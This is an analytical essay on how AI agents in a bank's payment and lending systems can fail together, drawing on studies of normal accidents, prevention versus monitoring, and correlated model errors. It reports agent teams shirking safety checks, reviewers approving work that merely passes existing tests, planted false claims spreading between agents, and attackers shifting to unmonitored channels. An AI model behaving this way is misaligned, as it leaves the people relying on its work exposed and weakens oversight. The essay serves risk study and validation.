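The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first half of this argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) classifies technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators struggle to understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little time to step in. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine into an unforeseen accident, which can spread before operators understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

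The payments example is complex in this sense, since nobody planned for resent payments to raise the fraud scores. It is not very tightly coupled, because staff had most of a working day to notice the backlog before the liquidity agent lent the money. If the agent had been lending spare cash every few minutes, staff would have had almost no time to notice.

Engineers usually respond to such risks by adding alarms and backups. Perrow argued that this can backfire, because each safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest, and because people take more risks when they feel protected. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell his example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety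 feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A bank could make a similar mistake if it tried to protect customers from late payments by automatically releasing any payment that staff had not reviewed within four hours. A thief could then submit more suspicious payments than staff could review in that time, and the system would release the rest.

Perrow concluded that nobody should build systems of this type if an accident would be extremely serious. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams, and replied that some organizations run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices that this research recommends, including independent channels for making decisions, authority for the people closest to the danger, continuous training, and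 learning from near misses. In a bank, this could mean that a payments clerk may switch off the release agent without asking a manager, and that staff investigate any day when holds rise well above normal, even if no harm follows.

Leveson, who developed STPA, and her co-authors disagree with both sides. They point out that the organizations in these studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or divert planes. The good safety records therefore seem to support Perrow. The high-reliability researchers also described people who knew almost everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems and had just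 over 4,000 critical components. A bank whose agents run on a vendor's changing model is probably closer to the Shuttle. Its goals also conflict more than an air traffic controller's, because it wants payments to go out quickly and spare cash to earn interest.

Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen the links between its parts, as air traffic control does. They can do this without predicting every cause of an accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing why it might sink. Such designs usually sacrifice some functionality or efficiency, and engineers alone cannot decide how much of either is worth giving up for safety.

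### Permanent harm and the limits of review

Nagaraj and Lee state the second half of the argument mathematically. They distinguish three kinds of control: review, which detects harmful actions; rollback, which undoes them or limits their reach; and prevention, which removes the agent's ability to take them.

Their first result concerns a limit on expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of an agent's sessions. Suppose an irreversible transfer costs at least θ and occurs in a share p of sessions, where p is below 1%. Even if review and rollback eliminated every other loss, the worst 1% of sessions would include all of these transfers. The average loss in that 1% is therefore at least

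θ × p / 0.01

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, which gives nearly $30,000, well above the institution's limit of $2,500. More review and rollback cannot lower this figure, because the proof assumes that neither affects these transfers. The institution has to use prevention to reduce p to 0.05% or less. In their full calculation, where many transfers cost far more than $50,000, the cheapest acceptable design removes about 99% of them, even though prevention costs four times as much per unit as review.

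A bank that set its limit on the 99th percentile of losses could miss the problem, because the transfers occur in fewer than 1% of sessions. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, adding review and rollback brought that percentile below $2,500, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never fell that low. With review alone, each session still had a 0.066% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, or about 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year.

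### Shared faults in a large group of agents

The second result concerns many agents that share a model. Each agent makes its own mistakes, and these average out as the group grows. A fault in the shared model affects every agent at once, so it does not average out. Let M be what such a fault costs per agent, p its probability in a given period, s the share of periods that count as the worst, and μ the average cost of an agent's own mistakes. If p is no larger than s, the average loss per agent in the worst periods approaches

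Mp/s + μ

as the number of agents grows. For example, suppose that an agent's own mistakes cost $150 per period on average, and that the shared fault occurs in 3% of periods and costs each agent another $1,000. In the worst 5% of periods, the fault is present three times out of five, so the average loss is $600 + $150, or $750 per agent. A bank with 2,000 agents has the same floor as one with two million. Without the shared fault, the figure would fall towards $150.

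Nagaraj and Lee add that an attacker could make this worse, because the reward for compromising a model grows with the number of agents that use it. They also show that buying different models may not be enough if the agents react to one another. Suppose that no two agents share a model, but each adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers. The group's average harm then rises from μ to μ/(1 − λ). If μ is $150 and λ is 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 under stress, the average harm is $167 in calm periods and $375 under stress. With stress in 3% of periods, the average is $292 over the worst 5% of periods and $173 over all periods.

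Separating the agents into groups that don't interact reduces the excess, but slowly. It falls from $119 to $23 with 16 groups and to $11 with 64. The whole effect depends on agents following their peers more closely under stress. Nagaraj and Lee assume that they do, and propose an experiment that could measure it.

### Ten years of monitoring

The third result covers everything a bank can do while an agent is running. If irreversible events occur at a constant rate Λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

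1 − e^(−ΛT)

In the model, the failure happens instantly, so monitors can detect it only afterwards and do not affect its rate. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 9.5%, even if the bank doubles the number of monitors, checks more often or lowers the alarm threshold. Removing nine tenths of the opportunities for such a failure lowers the rate to 0.1% a year and the ten-year chance to about 1%.

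Nagaraj and Lee confirm this in a simulation, but the simulation draws the time of the event independently of the monitoring, so it could not have produced any other result. They find that monitoring does determine whether the agent stays within its limits when harm builds up gradually and can be reversed.

They also argue that better detection can push criminals towards permanent harm. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that the bank monitors and one that it cannot. The attacker puts 14% of the effort into the unmonitored channel when the bank spends nothing on detection, and 99.8% at the highest spending they tried. The harm done through that channel more than doubles. A thief who gives up when controls improve would not behave this way, so this is a reason for a bank to ask where attackers will go next, not a reason to spend less on detection.

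### How much follows from the definitions

The first result depends on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action, but some reviews can. A person who checks a $180,000 payment before it leaves may well prevent the loss. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, and note that if review stops a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss in their formula is multiplied by 1 − q. In their full calculation, the average loss in the worst 1% was about $148,000 before any prevention. To reduce that to $2,500, review would have to stop more than 98% of the irreversible transfers. That would be hard for tired people with a long queue, but it isn't mathematically impossible. In the simulation that left 660 catastrophes a year, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined.

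The third result has a similar gap. There is often some time between ordering a real payment and the moment it becomes irreversible, and a monitor can help during that time. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a commitment in stages changes what the agent can do, and therefore counts as prevention. By this definition, the checkpoint in Singapore's SAFR design is also prevention when it pauses a payment for a person to approve, although its designers present it as a runtime safeguard. Counting every control that can act in time as prevention makes the claim that only prevention works true almost by definition.

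It is still useful to ask whether each control acts before or after the harm becomes permanent. An alert that reaches the payments team ten minutes after the money has gone is too late, however accurate it is. But a delay has little value by itself. Suppose the agent orders an irreversible bad payment at a rate of 1% a year, and every payment waits two hours before it leaves. If nobody looks at the waiting payments, the ten-year chance of a loss is still 9.5%. If staff catch 80% of the bad ones in time, it falls to 2%. This reduction depends on both prevention and monitoring, which the headline result obscures.

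The proof also assumes that the rate stays constant for the whole period. In practice, a bank that monitors its agent will find near misses and can respond by narrowing the agent's permissions, as the high-reliability researchers would recommend. Nagaraj and Lee could again count the narrower permissions as prevention, but without monitoring, the bank would not have known to narrow them.

Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers, as they do with their harm formula, and they concede that an organization may have seen at most one failure across all its agents in its history. A bank can therefore use the results to decide what kind of control to consider, but not to calculate how much of it is needed. That calculation for the second result, for example, would require knowing how often a shared model fails everywhere at once.

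### Preventive measures for the payment system

A bank could apply six kinds of preventive measure to the payments example:

| Measure | Possible version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing permissions | The release agent cannot pay new payees; staff do it | Staff time |
| Settlement delay | Payments to new payees wait two hours | Urgent payments arrive late |
| Reversible transactions | The bank lends overnight only on terms that let it recall the money the same evening | Lower interest |
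| Spending cap | The liquidity agent cannot lend more than a fixed amount | Idle cash on some nights |
| Separating systems | Eight copies of the release agent serve different customers with separate credentials | More systems to run and staff |
| Different models | The release agent investigates with a different model from the vendor's | Two models to validate |

Removing a permission is the simplest measure and makes the system less complex. If 3% of the day's 10,000 payments go to new payees, ten reviewers can handle them in an hour. Nagaraj and Lee recommend sending large irrevocable payments along such a separate route, with its own authorization. They argue that the protection lasts because a criminal with better tools still cannot use a permission the agent does not have, whereas detection has to improve as fast as the criminals do. But the bank probably bought the agent largely to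 investigate payments to unfamiliar payees.

The spending cap would have helped most on the morning of the update. If the cap had been $40 million above the normal amount, the bank could have covered the shortage with the $40 million it can borrow at short notice. The cap costs the bank money on nights when it really does have an extra $100 million and can lend only $40 million of it. At 4% annual interest, the idle $60 million would have earned about $6,600 that night. The bank loses less if the central bank pays interest on the balance.

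Like the lifeboats, the cap works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the failure. It would have limited the loan just as well if someone had mistyped a threshold. It is less reliable on days when the bank has unusually little cash to spare, because even normal lending may then be too much. Staff will also want exceptions on days with plenty of cash, and someone has to decide who can grant them.

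Caps on single payments are weaker, because the release agent's $250,000 limit does not stop it from sending a thief a hundred payments of $200,000. The bank would also need to cap the total sent to new payees in an hour, and on a busy day that cap would hold up legitimate payments.

Delaying payments or making them reversible can also cause problems. A payment held for two hours still needs cash that day, so the liquidity agent has to count it. If the agent counts only payments already sent, as it did on the morning of the update, the delay would cause the shortage the bank wants to avoid. Reversible payments protect a customer who has paid a thief, but they also let a dishonest buyer receive goods and then recall the money, so an honest supplier may refuse to ship until the payment is final.

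Separation limits how far a failure can spread between agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a failure that directly causes two more on average can reach 80% of the agents, and dividing them into eight isolated groups reduces this to 10%. An attacker who gets into all eight groups reaches 80% again. The isolation also has to cover messages between agents, which a bank would miss if it separated only their passwords. If each failure directly causes an average of 0.8 more through shared tools and passwords, an outbreak stays small. If agents can also persuade one another to take harmful actions, and this adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of them.

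Separation alone would not have stopped the faulty update, because all eight copies of the release agent use the same vendor's scores. The bank would also need the vendor to update one group at a time. The first group would then have held about 625 ordinary payments, worth $12.5 million, and the bank could have kept the other seven on the old version. But staged updates take longer, which is a serious drawback when the update fixes a security flaw, and the vendor has to agree to run two versions at once.

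Using a different model for the investigations helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. The second model may also be less accurate, in which case the bank gives up some performance in normal operation for protection against a shared fault.

All these measures work only if someone has identified the right thing to prevent. Nagaraj and Lee's distinction between reversible and irreversible harm works well for a payment to a thief. It works less well for the 5,000 holds, since staff could have lifted any one of them in seconds. The harm became hard to reverse only when the liquidity agent lent the money that the held payments needed. A bank that looked for irreversible actions in the release agent's list of permissions would have found the releases but missed the holds.

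Even when a bank knows what to prevent, it also has a reason to do too little, because it pays for the idle cash and extra staff while other companies share the benefit. Nagaraj and Lee modelled 200 connected firms that each chose how much to spend on prevention. A compulsory minimum, set for each firm according to how much it endangered the others, reduced expected harm by 39%.

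## Does checking each agent show how the group will behave?

Agents that each pass their own validation can still be unsafe together. Suppose each trading agent sells its shares in a company once the price has fallen 1%, and each sale lowers the price by a further 0.1 percentage points. A validator who tests one agent sees a 1% fall become 1.1%. The agent passes because its rule limits the bank's loss and barely moves the market. But if forty agents follow the same rule, the 1% fall triggers all of them and becomes a 5% fall.

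With n agents, the total fall is 1 + 0.1n percent. Testing a single agent cannot reveal n, because n is a property of the market.

The outcome also depends on how far apart the agents' triggers are. Suppose the forty agents sell when the price has fallen 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2% and so on up to 4.9%. Each sale then sets off the next, and the price again falls 5%. If the triggers are 0.2 points apart, the first sale takes the fall only to 1.1%, the next agent does not sell until 1.2%, and the selling stops. Identical triggers produce a common-cause failure, closely spaced triggers produce a cascade, and widely spaced triggers produce neither. A validator who checked one agent at a time could pass all forty in all three cases.

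Language models can crowd together in this way without a fixed trading rule. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

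*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how the agents spread their requests. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other they saw different numbers. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, so only the grouping differed. With a model called Sol, groups that shared a number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25, though the agents' requests were almost the same in total. A validator who ran every prompt separately could not have told the two conditions apart.

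### Credit decisions that pass every local check

A group of systems can also break a rule that each member appears to follow. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, of the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory, simulated 200 components that approve or refuse credit. The two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thin credit files, so its scores are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's score and approves the applicant if the result is above a cut-off. The local check requires only that applicants with the same final score get the same decision.

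For example, suppose two applicants both score 70 and the cut-off is 60. The uncertainty is 6 points for the applicant with a long credit history and 13 for the one with little credit history. A component that subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty gives them 68.2 and 66.1 and approves both. A more cautious component that subtracts the full uncertainty gives them 64 and 57 and refuses the applicant with little credit history.

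In the simulation, the components grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component ever failed its check. When a monitor measured the gap and restricted some components whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, it stayed at about 5.2.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The components are simple formulas, and the researchers programmed the rise in caution, so the gap was bound to widen. The monitor also received the true gap without delay. The result does not really depend on having many components, because the local check was too narrow, and a validator who compared approval rates by group could have found the gap in a single component. It is therefore better to start from the outcome that matters, such as approval rates across the whole loan portfolio, and measure it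 directly. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that an institution's pattern of outcomes also matters under fair-lending law.

### When separate checks do combine

Engineers can sometimes work out how a whole system will behave from checks on its parts. To do this, they give each part a conditional guarantee: its output will stay within certain limits as long as its inputs do. The checks combine if other parts, or known facts about the surroundings, guarantee every condition that a part relies on. The payments bank could try to write such guarantees for its three agents:

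| Agent | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's agent | Payments resemble those in its tests | Payments worth at most $10 million a day score 30 or more |
| Release agent | Every payment arrives with a score | It holds only payments that score 30 or more |
| Liquidity agent | At most $10 million is on hold | The bank keeps enough cash for the held payments |

The first two guarantees satisfy the condition in the last row. If validators confirm each row separately, they can conclude that held payments won't leave the bank short of cash, without running the three agents together. The vendor's guarantee failed on the morning of the update, so the conclusion no longer held, but the bank would at least have known which figure to monitor.

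The selling agents have no such set of guarantees. A guarantee that an agent will lose about 1.1% holds only if few others sell at the same time, and none of the agents guarantees that condition.

Combining guarantees takes more care when there is a feedback loop. Because customers resend held payments, the vendor's inputs depend partly on its own earlier scores. Engineers can still combine the guarantees if each hour's guarantee relies only on the hour before and everything starts within its limits. They can't do so this way if each round of resending can push the total a little higher.

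Combining guarantees also weakens them when each holds only most of the time. If each of k parts breaks its guarantee with probability at most ε, all of the guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − kε, even if the failures are related. With ε at 1%, this lower bound is 97% for three parts and 60% for forty.

Messages in ordinary language make the method much harder to use. Software can easily check that a score lies between 0 and 100, but to check the sentence "the customer has confirmed the payment", it would have to determine which payment the customer meant and whether the reply was genuine. Xie and colleagues tested three language models on whether a claim followed from established facts, and the models were right 71% to 83% of the time. A guarantee based on such a check would depend on a judgment that is wrong about one time in five.

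Standard message formats only partly prevent misunderstandings between agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes misunderstandings even among agents that ran on the same software. In one case, an agent that handled a phone app did not tell its supervisor agent what format a username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. This could have happened even if every message had been correctly formatted. A bank can reduce the problem by requiring agents to pass the amount, payee and confirmation number in fixed fields, and by blocking any action based on free text alone. These rules would work for releasing a payment but not for most of an investigation.

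### How one false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues' formula for the growth of false claims assumes that agents copy one another, and they also measured this copying. They used six common frameworks to build groups of three or four agents, and planted one false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in one agent's instructions in each group. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on the claim, and in the sixth 89% did. The reviewer in each group did not stop the claim from spreading.

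How far a claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, a claim reached every agent if it started with the coordinator, but only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other if it started with an ordinary worker. Delay in correcting the claim also mattered, because agents built further work on it. A correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, while a correction at the sixth came after nearly four.

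These results overstate how gullible the agents are, because the researchers put the claim in the agents' instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false statement into a message, it almost never reached the final result, except in one setting, where it did so in 47% of runs. Statements that looked like legitimate guidance usually reached the final result.

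A validator should therefore plant errors in sources the agents have reason to trust. In the payments example, these are the fraud score and any agent that distributes work to the others. A test that used only obvious nonsense could make the group look much safer than it is.

### Nobody checks the joint result

Groups can also fail when every statement their agents make is true. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures that become more or less common in a group from failures that only a group can have. Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 records of agent groups working on programming, mathematics and general tasks in seven frameworks, and the collection seems to contain both types. Six experts studied 150 of the records and listed 14 kinds of failure, which a language model then used to label the whole collection.

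| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps; not recognizing that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning; straying from the task |
| Checking of the result | 24% | Incorrect checks; missing or incomplete checks |

A validator could probably find many of these failures by testing one agent, because an agent can repeat a step or act against its own reasoning even when working alone. Failures of checking are easier to miss because the group appears to have a safeguard. In one example, a chess program compiled and passed its reviews but didn't work properly, because it had never been tested against the rules of chess. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the shares may be different today.

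Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that reviewers in a simulated software company similarly tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In a simulated consultancy, agents that raised ethical objections got no answer, and their colleagues stopped including them in emails. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, human raters scored the groups' proposals 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, against 0.72 for a single agent's. The gap nearly closed with the newer Opus 4.5 in two of three settings, and there was little or no gap with OpenAI's models.

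To look for the cause, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. They had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the targets, and the researchers measured how many cases the finished software caught.

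Each combination of model and team design was run about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two older or smaller models. On a second task, recommending news without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A bank could not have predicted these gaps from the model's ability or from its team's results on the other task.

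Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, notice the missed cases, and fix them. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This doesn't prove that the behaviours cause the gap, since a run that aimed for safety from the start might also include more testing. The link was weaker on the news task.

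Reviews by other agents helped little, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and one programmer took responsibility for the safety of the whole, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the single agent's level. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

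For a validator, the main implication is to look for someone who must check the joint result and can change it. Nobody at the payments bank had to check whether the overnight loan left enough for the held payments. This remedy partly matches what banks call effective challenge, but the safety lead was one of the programmers, so it had authority but wasn't independent. The study used only Anthropic models, and the researchers deliberately chose conflicting goals, so a bank shouldn't expect gaps of the same size on routine work.

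### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those studies share a goal, but many of the agents that a bank's systems deal with will work for customers, suppliers or other banks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each agent serves one user, using up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, researchers' agents share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the team achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, and the coordinator achieved 64%.

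Much of the trouble came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Validating one agent alone would not reveal this, because it would have no other agents to wait for.

In another setting, personal assistants place a shared order or booking, and one user makes a specific request. The other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had read the message by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. A validator who checked only whether the agents sent their messages would have missed the problem. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block.

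The researchers also found that a team could outperform the coordinator after its agents received new instructions. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments and rebook the patients they displaced. At first, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases and the coordinator in 84.3%. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% after the researchers told their agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient regardless of who supplied it, and to book before ending the call. The researchers tested these instructions only on teams, so a coordinator might have improved too.

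No single remedy worked everywhere. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the shared orders was no better than a rerun. More communication did not always help either, since Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better when the agents could not message one another. A validator should therefore repeat the group test after adding a safeguard, even if it has worked in another system.

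### Reviews that reduced errors

Review can also improve a system's results. In one programming system, the original reviewers mostly looked for superficial faults, such as code that would not compile. Cemri and colleagues added a step in which an agent compared the program with the user's overall goal, and task success rose by 15.6% with the same underlying model.

Xie and colleagues put software between the agents. It split each message into separate claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and returned contradictory ones to the sender. Across their attack tests, 89% to 94% of runs ended without the false claim in the final result, depending on how strict the software was. That share fell to 32% when agents reviewed their own messages instead, and to 3% when the software detected false claims but did not block them. The strictest version used about four and a half times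 as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per successful run as self-review, and took more than twice as long.

A larger comparison also supports a central checking point. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents. It found that, compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when they had a central coordinator, according to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026). The study found no clear statistical link between error growth and how well the groups performed. A bank can take the result as a reason to try a checkpoint, but not as an estimate of how often its own agents would fail.

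Review can also remove correct answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case where criticism among agents suppressed a correct minority view. So a validator should test the reviewer like any other component, by giving it some work with known errors and some without. The validator can then easily measure the share of errors the reviewer catches and the share of good work it rejects.

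### How far laboratory groups resemble a bank's

The payments bank differs from these experiments in ways that should make its agents safer. Its payment agents exchange mostly numbers, their permissions are narrow, and its staff can intervene. Most of the experiments involve programming or office tasks, and none moves real money. In several, the researchers built in the conflicts, and the groups usually run without human help.

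Other differences make the experimental results too optimistic. Most groups had fewer than a dozen agents, although some of the clinic teams had 52. The researchers could see every message and change every agent, while a bank cannot look inside its vendor's system. Many laboratory runs also cover at most a few hours of simulated or real work, so habits, exceptions and software updates have little time to accumulate.

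Faulty runs can also be hard to recognize. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing groups of agents, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models asked to identify the failure may disagree. A bank's group test therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, such as whether the account at the central bank still covers every held payment.

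The time and tokens required limit how often a bank can run such tests. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with every way of organizing the agents uses 5.4 billion tokens and takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another. A bank could do many runs at the same time, but its standard tests for vendor updates would still have to be much shorter.

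## Do systems built on the same AI model fail together?

The payments bank counts on its release agent's investigations to catch what the vendor's agent misses. A second check like this, a backup agent, or a mix of several models adds cost but little safety if the systems tend to fail on the same cases.

Suppose ten agents each fail in 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ cases (0.01¹⁰). If instead a tenth of each agent's failures have a cause that makes all ten fail, they fail together in about one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 1%). Adding an eleventh agent exposed to the same cause would not lower that rate, although it would make joint failure a hundred times less likely if failures were independent.

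### The common-cause share and the single-factor model

Engineers in nuclear power and the process industries use this second calculation, which they call the beta-factor model. β is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups. If each of n components fails with probability p, they all fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term soon dominates. For safety hardware, engineers often assume a β between 1% and 10%. At 10%, backups make a total failure at most ten times rarer, whether there is one or nine.

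The model treats a shared cause as all or nothing, which suits a faulty vendor update. It suits a badly scanned invoice less well, because a bad scan makes every agent more likely to err without making all of them fail. Banks already have a model for this second pattern, since a recession raises every borrower's risk but does not bankrupt everyone. In the single-factor model, borrower i defaults if

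√ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ < Φ⁻¹(p)

Z is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, whose cumulative function is Φ. The average probability of default is p, and ρ determines how strongly the borrowers depend on the economy. Once Z is known, defaults are independent, and each has the probability

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ Z) / √(1 − ρ)]

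International capital rules set ρ between 12% and 24% for most loans to companies, and base capital on a value of Z so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years. With p at 1% and ρ at 20%, about 0.5% of borrowers default in an ordinary year and 15% in the thousand-year one. With ρ at 50%, the thousand-year figure rises to 42%. The same would hold for a large group of agents, with Z standing for whatever conditions they share. A bank that knows its agents' average failure rate is 1% but doesn't know ρ therefore knows little about how many could fail on the worst day. Banks can estimate ρ for loans from decades of defaults, but they have no such record for agents.

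### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson doubted that the versions would fail independently. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written without discussing their work. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

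Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests. They failed together in 1,255, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared some of the same faults. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of the two.

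Programs written separately can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder for all of them. If the chance of failure averages p and varies from input to input with variance V, two such programs fail together with probability p² + V. Suppose that 1% of invoices are badly scanned, and that an agent misreads half of those and 0.5% of the rest, or about 1% overall. Two such agents, built separately, would both misread about 25 invoices in 10,000, compared with about one if their errors were independent.

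Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one small program, and that voting could still be worthwhile even if it worked less well than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are independent.

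In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three programming languages by AI agents running on many different models. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

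Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It removed mistakes that only one program made, including those of a program that failed 10,469 times. But almost a third of the possible groups still failed, typically in 419 tests, because at least two of their members shared a fault.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Runs of the same model share most of their errors on some tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. Correlation inflates the variance here by the same factor as for loan defaults, so thirty answers from different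 models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Some of this agreement may arise only because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still failed together more often than this baseline predicts.

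More capable models seem to agree more often when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues found this even for models with different makers and designs, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. Newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with the 98% expected from three independent judges of the same accuracy.

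*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Twelve mostly older models wrote programs, and the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Voting among five programs still achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when one model wrote all five. The failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, than on typical inputs.

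Buying models from different vendors reduces shared errors less than one might hope. On the leaderboard with 60% agreement, two models from the same company agreed in error only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5 points. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different vendors and 0.40 between Google's own. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but a vote among eleven strong and weak models was slightly less accurate than a vote among the three strong ones.

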